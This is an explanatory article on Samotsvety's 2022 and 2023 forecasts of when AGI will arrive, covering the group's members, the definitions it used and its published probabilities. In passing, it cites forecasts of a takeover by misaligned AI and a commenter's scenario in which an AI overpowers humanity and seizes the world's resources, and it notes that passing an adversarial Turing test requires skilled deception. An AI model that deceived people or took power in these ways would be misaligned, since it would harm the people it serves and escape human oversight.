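# Samotsvety's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

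## Who are Samotsvety, and what did they publish about AGI?

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who estimate the probabilities of future events, mostly in politics and technology. In September 2022 and January 2023, the group published its probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by certain years. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the valuable work people do, at about the same cost or less. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that used a similar definition, called the concept "notoriously thorny" to define, and Samotsvety used a different definition in each of its two rounds of forecasts.

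Transformative AI, a related term, means AI that changes the economy or society as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. This term's usage also varies. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, an investigation of forecasts like these, defines the milestone by capability rather than effects, so such an AI could arrive in a laboratory some time before anything outside changed.

### The forecasters

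Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety. They had been forecasting as a team on Foretell, a website that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran as a pilot project on technology and security policy. On such sites, users give probabilities for questions with deadlines, and the operators score them once the answers are known. The three met regularly to discuss questions from different angles, according to an article by the platform's operators excerpted on Samotsvety's *Media mentions* page. They ranked first among the teams in 2020 and 2021, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*.

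The platform has since changed names and owners. In January 2022 it became part of INFER, a programme at the University of Maryland. Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, presented INFER to forecasters as a source of early warning about science and technology. The research organisation RAND later took it over as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND has ended the programme and keeps the site as a read-only archive. In accounts of Samotsvety's record, "Foretell", "CSET-Foretell" and "INFER" all refer to this platform.

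The founders then invited others. Samotsvety says they looked for very strong accuracy and sensible comments, and found most of their recruits on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and a few more on INFER and Metaculus, which are similar sites. Lifland wrote that they had applied no ideological test. But he acknowledged that some strong forecasters joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the tilt matters more for forecasts about AI than it would for forecasts about elections.

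Press coverage often describes the members as superforecasters, meaning people formally recognised for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The idea comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* recounts that five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now awards the title of superforecaster.

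Eight of the sixteen people on Samotsvety's membership page hold the superforecaster title, and none of the three founders does. Samotsvety's website quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's description of the group as "some of the best superforecasters in the world", which is therefore imprecise as a statement about credentials. The lack of a title is little evidence about skill either way, since the founders' reputation rests on their results at Foretell and INFER.

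Samotsvety has published on several subjects besides AGI. Its list of publications begins with a 2021 report on prediction markets, which the three founders wrote for the lending company Upstart. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within the next month. A post from October 2024 covers catastrophes that could kill more than a million people in a single year. Most of this work is about whether events will happen within months or a few years, while the question of when AGI will arrive needs a different kind of answer.

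### What a forecast over dates is

In October 2022 the group gave a 16% probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the following year. A single probability was enough because the question specified a deadline. The question of when AGI will arrive doesn't, so a forecaster has to give the probability that it will arrive by each of many possible dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100.

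These probabilities form a curve when plotted against the year. The curve cannot fall, because an AGI that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2050. It does not have to reach 100%, because a forecaster may think that AGI will never come, for instance because a catastrophe stops technological progress first.

Separately from Samotsvety, the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model that estimates how much computation AGI might need, by comparison with brains and with evolution, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, summarises the result as an 8% chance of AGI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability that AGI arrives after 2030 but by 2050 is therefore 39% (47% minus 8%).

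The same curve also shows the year in which the forecast reaches a given probability. Cotra's reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. The year in which a curve reaches 50% is the median date, which people usually quote as someone's "timeline".

A forecaster's median date for AGI is the date by which they think it is as likely to have arrived as not, so half the probability still lies on later dates or on AGI never arriving. Two people can share a median of 2052 even if one thinks AGI is quite likely to arrive in the 2030s and the other nearly rules that out. Some forecasts have no median this century. For example, another model in Epoch's comparison, which relies mainly on how long AI research has gone on without success, gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

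These percentages express degrees of belief rather than measured frequencies, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that published probabilities on the same subject, described its own as fair betting odds, meaning that it would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against the proposition at those odds. Samotsvety's numbers can be read the same way.

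### The 2022 survey

The first set of forecasts grew out of a book review. On 1 September 2022 Lifland, under the username elifland, published *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a long critique of the philosopher William MacAskill's book about the moral importance of the long-term future. Among many other points, Lifland disputed MacAskill's estimate of about 3% for the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century, and put it at 35% instead.

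One piece of evidence in the review came from Samotsvety, which had spent a few weekly meetings working through a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism", but almost all the forecasters seemed to put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. In the comments, a reader named Peter Wildeford asked Lifland to share the group's numbers on AI takeover and AI timelines.

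The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, separately requested three probabilities: that someone would develop AGI in the next 20 years, that someone would do so by 2100, and that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. Lifland added two questions arising from the book review, one on takeover by misaligned AI and one on transformative AI, both by 2100. He published the members' survey answers on 9 September, eight days after the review, without their reasons, which they had no time to write up.

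Two weeks after the survey, the foundation's Future Fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its mind about three propositions nearly the same as those in the survey. It said that being wrong about them would affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund's starting probability of AGI by January 2043 was 20%, which Nick Beckstead of the fund gave as a personal estimate. An argument that moved the fund to 10% or to 45% would have earned $500,000. The fund had only a couple of months to use Samotsvety's answers before its team resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

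### The 2023 forecast

The next request came from Epoch (now Epoch AI), which was compiling a review of existing forecasts and asked the group to update its estimate. The members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss their predictions, and Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published the results three days later in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. Lifland took part but did not sign the post.

The review, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (2023), is dated 17 January, four days before the meeting. Epoch first published it with the group's September figures and later replaced them with the January forecasts. The current version therefore contains forecasts made after the date it carries.

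Epoch's review covers five explicit models and five judgement-based forecasts, including a survey of AI researchers and the Metaculus community forecast. Epoch's staff weighted the judgement-based forecasts by how much they trusted each one, and gave Samotsvety's the most weight. For every forecast, the review gives the probability of AGI or transformative AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years in which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

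Samotsvety's post gives all six numbers for six of its eight forecasters. The other two gave no year by which AGI is 90% likely, because they think the probability that it ever arrives is between 80% and 90%. The 2022 survey had asked only for probabilities by fixed dates, including two for AGI, so readers had to guess the median date from two points on the curve.

In the 2022 survey, the group's pooled probability of AGI within 20 years was 32%. In the 2023 forecast, its pooled probability of AGI by 2030 was about 30%, and the individual median dates averaged 2041.

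### Who took part

Eleven people answered the 2022 survey: Lifland and the ten others thanked in the post for their forecasts. Of the ten contributors named in the 2023 post, eight had also taken part in 2022, while Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur were new. Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov appear only in the 2022 round. The backgrounds below come from the group's membership page, where nearly all these profiles date from May 2023.

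| Name | Background | Lists superforecaster title | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolga Bilge | Mathematics student | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juan Cambeiro | Epidemiology student, biosecurity fellow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Molly Hickman | Data analyst at a forecasting institute | No | Yes | No |
| Aaron Ho | No profile on the page | – | No | Yes |
| Greg Justice | Business student | No | Yes | Yes |
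| Vidur Kapur | Degrees in medicine and public health | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jared Leibowich | Data scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli Lifland | Works on AI alignment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alex Lyzhov | Doctoral student in machine learning | No | Yes | No |
| Jonathan Mann | Works in finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuño Sempere | Consultant, former forecasting researcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pablo Stafforini | Philosopher by training, editor | No | Yes | Yes |
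| Misha Yagudin | Runs a research organisation | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of Samotsvety's forecasters are generalists. In the 2022 post, Lifland counted about five with some level of AI expertise. One example given was having spent part of a final undergraduate year researching the robustness of AI systems, then taken a job applying AI to reasoning.

The 2023 post lists eight individual forecasts without names, labeled F1 to F9 with F2 missing. It thanks ten contributors for joining the discussion "and/or" submitting forecasts, so two of them have no forecast in the list. Either newcomer may be among the eight who do, so the forecasts may not come from the same eight people who had taken part before.

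Because the table is anonymous, readers can't use it to track how one forecaster's dates changed. Lifland later became one of three full-time authors of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, and discussed it at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Readers can compare Lifland's later dates with the group's average from January 2023, but they can't identify a row of the table as Lifland's.

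## What did "AGI" mean in each forecast?

Samotsvety's members forecast three different milestones. In the 2022 survey they gave separate probabilities for transformative AI and for AGI as the FTX Foundation defined it. In January 2023 they forecast when a system would be able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test. The FTX Foundation's definition depends on how much AI changes the world and the 2023 definition on how well a system can pass for a person in conversation, so an AI could meet either one years before the other.

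### Transformative AI in the 2022 survey

Lifland's question about transformative AI by 2100 came with a condition, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe". For the meaning of the term, the survey post linked to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay written for Open Philanthropy. Roughly, Karnofsky meant AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition in the same essay counts an AI as transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

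- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

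Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a broader term than AGI. An AI that greatly accelerated a few sciences could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. The essay also acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other, and Lifland's question, as published, doesn't specify which one it uses.

The condition about catastrophe raises the answer. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that a war or a pandemic ends AI development before transformative AI arrives, and an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if nothing like that happens. The forecaster would answer 80% to Lifland's question, but 72% (80% of the remaining 90%) if the question didn't include the condition.

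### The FTX Foundation's AGI

The FTX Foundation's questions had no such condition, so forecasters had to allow for catastrophes that might prevent AGI. The survey post quoted the core of the foundation's definition. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) gave a full version two weeks later.

Their definition starts from an imagined world in which AI can fully substitute for human labour. In that world, any job that a person can do can also be done for $25 an hour or less by some computer program, though not necessarily the same one for every job. Some companies consist entirely of AI managers and AI workers. Under this definition, AGI has arrived once AI systems power a transformation "comparably profound", in economic terms or otherwise, to the one such a world would bring.

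The imagined world only sets how large the change must be. AI could cause a change that large without taking over every job, and Beckstead and colleagues cited emotional support as an example of work that people might keep. They thought an AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably count. They also warned that gross world product might stop being a useful measure if events became strange enough. If AI caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's future, that would automatically count as the arrival of AGI. Forecasters should therefore raise their probability of AGI if they expect AI to destroy humanity and lower it if they expect a pandemic to do so first.

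It remains unclear how large a transformation cheap substitutes for all human labour would cause. Beckstead and colleagues guessed that it would be "pretty large", but they told contestants to make whatever assumptions seemed right. So two forecasters could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2042 and still answer differently, because one expects full automation to multiply economic growth and the other expects a more modest effect.

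The foundation's AGI is harder to reach than Karnofsky's transformative AI in two ways. The foundation measures AGI by the replacement of all human labour, while Karnofsky's job criterion covers about half. The foundation's definition also requires the transformation to be under way, while an AI that could do most jobs would meet Karnofsky's criterion even if its developer had not yet released it. The survey's two answers for 2100 therefore differ in both the milestone and the condition about catastrophe, so readers can't tell how much each contributes to the gap.

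### The 2023 definition

Yagudin and colleagues defined the arrival of AGI as the moment somebody develops a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In this version, the AI competes against a "top-5%" person who can consult experts on different subjects. Here, "top-5%" means doing better than 95% of people on questions that test both general and specialised knowledge.

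The test is adversarial if the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the human participants try in good faith to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. With ten judges and nine human participants, for example, the AI would pass if five judges each rated it above only three of the nine, even if the other five judges rated it below all nine.

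Giving the human participants access to experts makes the test harder. A judge can ask about tax law or organic chemistry and expect a good answer from everyone. But it also helps the AI, because broad knowledge no longer gives it away as a machine.

The group adapted this definition from the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which Yagudin and colleagues' post links to. In that question, "long" meant at least two hours of conversation, and "informed" meant that the judges and human participants were experts in current AI and its failures. The group's published wording includes neither requirement, so it could cover a short conversation with judges who know little about AI.

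The rationale on Metaculus for testing general intelligence through conversation is that an AI would need extensive knowledge of the world, common sense and the ability to reason at least as well as people do. Manifold's *AGI When?* reproduces this rationale for a betting market on a similar test. To pass, an AI would also need to be very good at deception, which most jobs don't require. One commenter on the Manifold market argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as such a test demands. If so, a very capable AI might fail simply because its developer had trained it to be honest.

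### Quirks and the "in spirit" instruction

On 21 January 2023, the day the group met, Sempere argued in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* that people may still be able to recognize AI systems as AI long after those systems have large economic effects. The title refers to the film *Blade Runner*, in which investigators tell androids from humans by questioning them about certain emotions and memories.

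Sempere listed quirks that might identify a system as an AI. An image model might add watermarks or draw hands and teeth badly. A language model might produce bland text, overuse certain phrases, fail to recognise some jokes or lack information about recent events. Sempere had altered a personal photograph with the image model DALL-E 2 and was using it as a profile picture. The picture was useful even though an observer could tell how Sempere had made it. Similarly, an image model that draws teeth badly could still take work from thousands of artists.

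Sempere had just been forecasting on a question that defined AGI in almost the same words as the group did, and concluded that what mattered was closer to a system's real-world effects. The objection is persuasive because a judge can reliably identify a machine by a single quirk, even one that an employer could ignore because it doesn't spoil the work. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) later proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" built around work. The test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, would get a computer with internet access and ordinary software and be tested on its ability to do knowledge work.

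Yagudin and colleagues linked to Sempere's post and accepted that the definition was imperfect, but kept it. They told the forecasters to interpret it "in spirit" rather than "as is", to avoid "annoying edge cases". Forecasters who did so would not have to estimate whether anyone would bother to hold the test, or whether a watermark might reveal an otherwise excellent system. They could instead forecast AI's abilities, which were what Epoch and most readers wanted to know about.

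The instruction also leaves the forecasters without a shared threshold. If an AI does most office work but fails the test, members may disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and the published text has no rule for deciding who is right. The eight forecasters' dates may differ partly because they interpreted the spirit of the definition differently. A member who applied the test literally would tend to give later dates than one who ignored its quirks, even if both expected the same progress in AI.

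Samotsvety's post names no panel or judge to decide whether a system counts as AGI. A loose definition can work if someone has the authority to interpret it. For example, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The companies agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would verify any such claim, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

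### The debate in the comments

The forecasts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called aogara responded within a day. Like Sempere, aogara thought that AI might transform the economy, or become capable of taking over the world, long before it could pass the test. Aogara added that an AI might also pass the test without mattering much. Regulation or high costs could keep it from replacing workers, and it might pose no existential risk because it had no goals of its own, had harmless goals, or was too weak to overpower humanity.

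The commenter, aogara, suggested several other things to forecast, including economic impact and existential risk. Forecasters could measure economic impact by GDP growth or by AI's share of the inputs to GDP. Anyone can check these figures each year, but they probably lag behind the most advanced systems. aogara suggested existential risk because a catastrophe could happen before any AI met the group's definition, but was unsure whether to forecast when humanity loses control or an earlier point of no return.

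The remaining suggestion was a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett about when the world's energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. This measure would still work if AI overpowered humanity, because although GDP might collapse, energy use would rise as the AI used the world's resources for its own purposes. By forecasting both energy use and economic impact, aogara suggested, the group might also reveal how likely it considered such a takeover.

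Misha Yagudin agreed with the criticism and pointed to the "in spirit" instruction, which Yagudin hoped had kept the forecasts from depending on edge cases. Sempere objected to GDP as a measure because it misses much of the value that people create. Wikipedia, for example, contributes little to GDP compared with its usefulness. Sempere also thought that language models might be subject to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use.

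Sempere's point about Wikipedia shows that GDP could miss important early gains. It is a weaker objection to using GDP to detect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would be hard to miss in economic statistics unless the economy collapsed. Neither Yagudin nor Sempere discussed energy consumption, which avoids both problems better than GDP does and is much easier to check than whether a system meets the spirit of a Turing test.

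A week later, aogara accepted that the group could reasonably forecast a concept that everyone recognises but can't define, but still doubted whether AGI is a single concept. AI might master language years before robotics or vision, and its economic effects and dangers might arrive at different times, so aogara wanted separate forecasts for each.

### Metaculus's four-part definition

Metaculus has another, better-known question about AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which does specify abilities separately. It requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The system must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions written for people.

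The other two parts are exams. *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires the system to average at least 90% across the subjects of a large question-and-answer test, with at least 75% in each. The system must also solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, and these are about as hard as the ones employers use in job interviews.

Samotsvety's definition doesn't require robotics. A program that only exchanges messages could meet it if it could talk convincingly about physical tasks. The Metaculus question requires that somebody has devised, tested and publicly announced a system, whereas Samotsvety's AGI arrives when somebody develops a system that could pass the test, even if nobody runs the test.

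*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the four-part definition too strict in one way and too lax in another. It is too strict because robotics lags behind other fields, so AI might do remote jobs or help with research well before it could build the car. It is too lax because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights, so a system might satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The review also mistakenly says that Samotsvety used this definition. The criticism about long projects does apply to Samotsvety's Turing test, if read literally.

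Forecasts on Metaculus give a rough idea of how much the choice of definition can matter. In October 2025, the site's estimate for the long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 2029. In March 2026, its estimate for the four-part question was September 2032, more than three years after the Turing test estimate. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimates date from different months and about ten times as many people had forecast on the four-part question.

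### Two invented systems

Suppose one company releases an AI that can do all remote work cheaply, but its writing is so distinctive that judges identify it as an AI within minutes. Another company develops an AI that passes the adversarial Turing test but costs $10,000 an hour to run. Whether each system counts as AGI depends on the definition.

| Definition | Does all remote work, easily unmasked | Passes the test, too expensive to use |
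|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | Probably counts | Counts only if its research could drive a historic transition |
| FTX Foundation's AGI | Probably counts, once in wide use | Doesn't count unless the cost falls |
| 2023 definition, read literally | Doesn't count | Counts |
| 2023 definition, read "in spirit" | Probably counts | Unclear |
| Metaculus's four-part definition | Doesn't count | Counts only if it also meets the other three requirements |

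The remote worker doesn't clearly meet Karnofsky's job criterion, because most of the world's jobs involve physical work. It is more likely to meet the science criterion, since much research happens at a computer. It would meet the FTX Foundation's definition if automating remote work alone changed the world as profoundly as automating everything. That might happen if the work included most of the thinking behind new technology.

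The AI that passes the test costs $10,000 an hour, 400 times the FTX Foundation's benchmark wage. It would also fail the definition in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, under which AI had to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Samotsvety's definition doesn't mention cost. A member would call this AI AGI if they took the spirit of the definition to be human-level thinking, but not if they took it to be economic importance.

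The 2022 survey used the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI, but Yagudin and colleagues compared their 2023 figures directly with the survey's, which they described as "a similar probability". A member whose expectations about AI had not changed between September and January could therefore have given different answers in the two rounds.

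## What did the forecasters answer in 2022 and 2023?

In September 2022, Samotsvety's pooled forecast was a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. In January 2023, the eight forecasters' answers averaged 31% by 2030 and 81% by 2100. People usually quote only these summary figures, but the members disagreed a good deal in both rounds. The group published each member's answers from the second round.

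### The 2022 answers

Lifland sent the members a survey with five questions, and eleven people answered. For each question, Samotsvety's post gives the lowest answer, the highest answer and a pooled figure, which Lifland calculated after leaving those two answers out. It also gives a second pooled figure for five members who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined the group. The questions about timelines produced these results:

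| Question | Pooled, all 11 | Pooled, the 5 members | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (FTX Foundation's definition) in the next 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI (FTX Foundation's definition) by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |

The group's pooled forecast gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. The most sceptical member put the chance at 10%, and the most confident put it at more than two-thirds. That range was wider than the one between 10% and 45%, the thresholds that the Future Fund set two weeks later for its $500,000 prizes. The group's pooled figures were higher than the fund's own forecasts for the same definition of AGI, which Beckstead and colleagues gave as 20% by January 2043 and 60% by 2100.

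In its two pooled figures for AGI, the group assigned 32 percentage points to the first 20 years, or 1.6 a year, and 41 points to the remaining years to the end of 2100, or about 0.7 a year. It therefore considered a typical year before 2042 more than twice as likely to bring AGI as a typical year after it. A straight line between the two figures gives a rough estimate of 2068 for when the probability reaches 50%. The date would be somewhat earlier if the chance per year declines gradually.

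No member gave AGI more than an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, so the member who gave the highest answer for the next 20 years, 70%, put at most 10 percentage points on the rest of the century. That member seems to have thought that AGI would either come fairly soon or probably not come this century.

When a reader asked about the wide ranges, Lifland replied that they are common for questions this difficult. He said a narrow range would have been more worrying, because it might have meant that the forecasters were copying one another. He added that on a few of the questions, most of the forecasts were fairly close together, with one or two people far from the rest at each end. The post doesn't identify those questions, and the group never published the eleven sets of answers.

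Samotsvety also did not publish its members' reasons. The closest substitute is the reasoning Lifland had set out in the book review eight days earlier. Lifland estimated an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, which is almost the same as the group's 81%.

Lifland started from Cotra's model of how much computation such an AI might need. One version assumes that developing it would take as many computations as all the animals in history performed, and still gives a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2100. Lifland didn't put much weight on the model as a whole, since every method of forecasting AI has serious limitations, but treated 50% as a soft lower bound.

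Lifland raised the estimate from there for several reasons. It seemed somewhat plausible to Lifland that developers could get to transformative AI by training systems with human feedback on many different tasks. Lifland gave only a 10–15% chance of transformative AI within ten years, but considered 80 years a very long time to improve the techniques. AI was also beginning to speed up AI research, for instance by making Google's programmers slightly more productive. And many of the people who had thought hardest about the question gave at least 67%. Lifland combined these intuitions with some allowance for being badly wrong, and thought the estimate could end up anywhere between 60% and 90% after further reflection.

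The review also reports a forecast by five members, including Lifland, on whether economic growth would stagnate this century for reasons other than a catastrophe. Their pooled answer was 5%, with a range of 1–10%. Lifland also answered 5%, a quarter of the 20% chance Lifland gave to a century without transformative AI. So Lifland expected the economy to keep growing in most cases where transformative AI didn't arrive.

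### Members from outside effective altruism

Lifland calculated the separate figures for the five members to reduce concerns about in-group bias, since people in effective altruism share arguments and friends and might have persuaded one another to give high numbers. Most of the five had had little contact with the movement before joining Samotsvety, and one had shared its aims without taking part.

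If the movement had made the group too confident about AGI, these five should have given lower probabilities. They did for the next 20 years, giving 26% against the whole group's 32%. But for 2100 they gave higher probabilities than the whole group, by four points for AGI and five for transformative AI. They gave lower probabilities on the survey's two questions about risk, with 14% against the whole group's 25% (range 3–91.5%) for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 23% against the whole group's 38% (range 4–98%) for an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070.

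The members from outside the movement were less worried about AI and slightly less likely to expect AGI soon, but no less confident that it would arrive this century. The differences in the timeline answers are small enough to be due to chance. The five are also part of the eleven, so the comparison understates how much they differed from the other six. If Lifland left out the highest and lowest answers here as well, each figure for the five is based on only three people's answers.

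The comparison also can't show influence that began after people joined. Several of the five had become more involved in effective altruism since joining, and the group had spent weeks discussing Carlsmith's report on AI risk. A survey taken before those meetings would have been a better test.

### What the two figures for 2100 imply about catastrophe

Only the question about transformative AI told forecasters to assume that no catastrophe would come first. If both questions had been about the same milestone, the difference between the answers would show how likely the group considered such a catastrophe. The probability of AGI by 2100 would be the probability that no catastrophe comes first, multiplied by the probability of AGI if none does:

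0.73 = P(no catastrophe first) × 0.81

Dividing 0.73 by 0.81 gives about 0.90, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI this century. Dividing the five members' figures, 0.77 by 0.86, also gives about 0.90.

This is only a rough reading, mainly because the FTX Foundation's AGI is also harder to reach. Some of the gap may reflect the chance that AI becomes transformative but never brings as much change as the foundation's definition requires. If so, the group's implied chance of catastrophe is below 10%.

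The 10% covers only disasters with causes other than AI, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so it is not an estimate of how likely humanity is to survive the century. The foundation counted human extinction caused by AI as the arrival of AGI.

Lifland also pooled each question separately, so the two people left out of one calculation were not necessarily the two left out of the other. Dividing one pooled figure by the other therefore doesn't give the pooled opinion of any particular group. Individual members may have had very different views. One gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance, barring catastrophe, but can't have given AGI by 2100 more than 80%. That person either saw at least a 20% chance of catastrophe or thought the two milestones were a long way apart.

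### The eight forecasts of 2023

In the second round, each forecaster gave probabilities for three years and dates for three probabilities. These six answers show the shape of each forecaster's probability curve far better than the two points from 2022.

Yagudin and colleagues published the following answers, using "AGI" to mean a system that can pass the adversarial Turing test, interpreted "in spirit". They don't explain in the post why there is no F2.

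| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year of 10% | Year of 50% | Year of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | Never |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | Never |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
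| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Geometric mean | 30% | 62% | 80% | 2026 | 2041 | 2163 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% | – | – | – |

F5, for example, thought there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2025, 35% by 2030, 73% by 2050, 90% by 2075 and 91% by 2100. F5's median date was 2037.

The forecasters agreed most about the near future. In January 2023, all eight gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by a date between 2025 and 2028. Their median dates spanned 26 years, from 2034 to 2060. Only six ever reached 90%, and their dates for it spanned 175 years, from 2075 to 2250.

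The probabilities for 2030 run from 20% to 40%, a much narrower range than for the 20-year question in 2022, where the highest answer was seven times the lowest. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because they differ in definition, number of forecasters and time span.

### An early forecaster and a late one

F1 had the earliest median date for AGI, 2034, and F9 had the latest, 2060. F1 gave a 75% chance that AGI would arrive by 2050, while F9 gave 44%.

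But F1 was the last in the group to reach 10%, in 2028, two years after F9. F1's probability then rose to 39% by 2030. F1 evidently thought that AGI was unlikely to arrive in the next few years but quite likely around the end of the decade. F9 spread the probability more evenly, with 13 points between 2026 and 2030 and another 21 over the following 20 years.

They also disagreed about how likely AGI would be by 2100 if it had not arrived by 2050. F1 gave a 25% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2050 and a 3% chance that it would arrive between 2050 and 2100, so about one in eight of the cases without AGI by 2050 would have it by 2100. F9 gave 56% and 23%, or about two in five. For F1, the absence of AGI in 2050 would probably mean that something had gone permanently wrong, while for F9 it could easily mean that the work was taking longer.

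F9 was more confident than F1 in the very long run, reaching a probability of 90% in 2250, a level F1 never reached. Summarizing each forecast as a single year, 2034 and 2060, would leave out this difference and their disagreement about the next few years.

### How to read the averages

In this round, the eight forecasters' median dates averaged 2041. Six of the dates ranged from 2034 to 2039 and averaged about 2037. The other two, F8's 2050 and F9's 2060, raised the group's average by more than four years.

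The middle of the list is a better guide than the mean to what a typical member thought. In order, the forecasters' median dates are 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060, so the middle is about 2038. If F9 had answered 2160 instead of 2060, the middle would be unchanged, but the mean would move to about 2054.

The middle date describes the group better, but the mean takes account of how late the two sceptics' dates are, which matters if they have noticed something the others missed. With only eight forecasters, both figures depend heavily on who happened to take part.

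The means for the three fixed years are less sensitive to extreme answers, because a probability can't go above 100% or below zero. For 2030, the mean and the median are both about 31%. The two other averages in the table, which combine the answers by multiplication, differ from the means by at most one percentage point.

Other publications give slightly different numbers for the same eight forecasts. Epoch AI's review gives a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with the chance reaching 10% in 2024, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2104. Epoch's staff fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. David Atkinson, who co-wrote the review, had first posted the results under Yagudin and colleagues' article, with 59% instead of 60% for 2050. 80,000 Hours quotes Samotsvety as giving about 28% by 2030, which matches Epoch's recalculation rather than the average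 of the forecasters' answers.

### The published intervals

Yagudin and colleagues added three intervals to each average, labelled 50%, 80% and 95% "CI", for confidence interval. The label is misleading because the intervals describe how much the eight forecasters disagreed. According to a footnote, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and the standard deviation measures how far the forecasters' answers typically lie from their average.

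| Question | Standard deviation | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 7 points | 26–35% | 21–40% | 16–45% |
| Probability by 2050 | 11 points | 55–70% | 48–77% | 41–84% |
| Probability by 2100 | 9 points | 74–87% | 69–93% | 62–99% |
| Year of 10% | 1.07 years | 2025.3–2026.7 | 2024.6–2027.4 | 2023.9–2028.1 |
| Year of 50% | 8.99 years | 2035–2047 | 2030–2053 | 2024–2059 |
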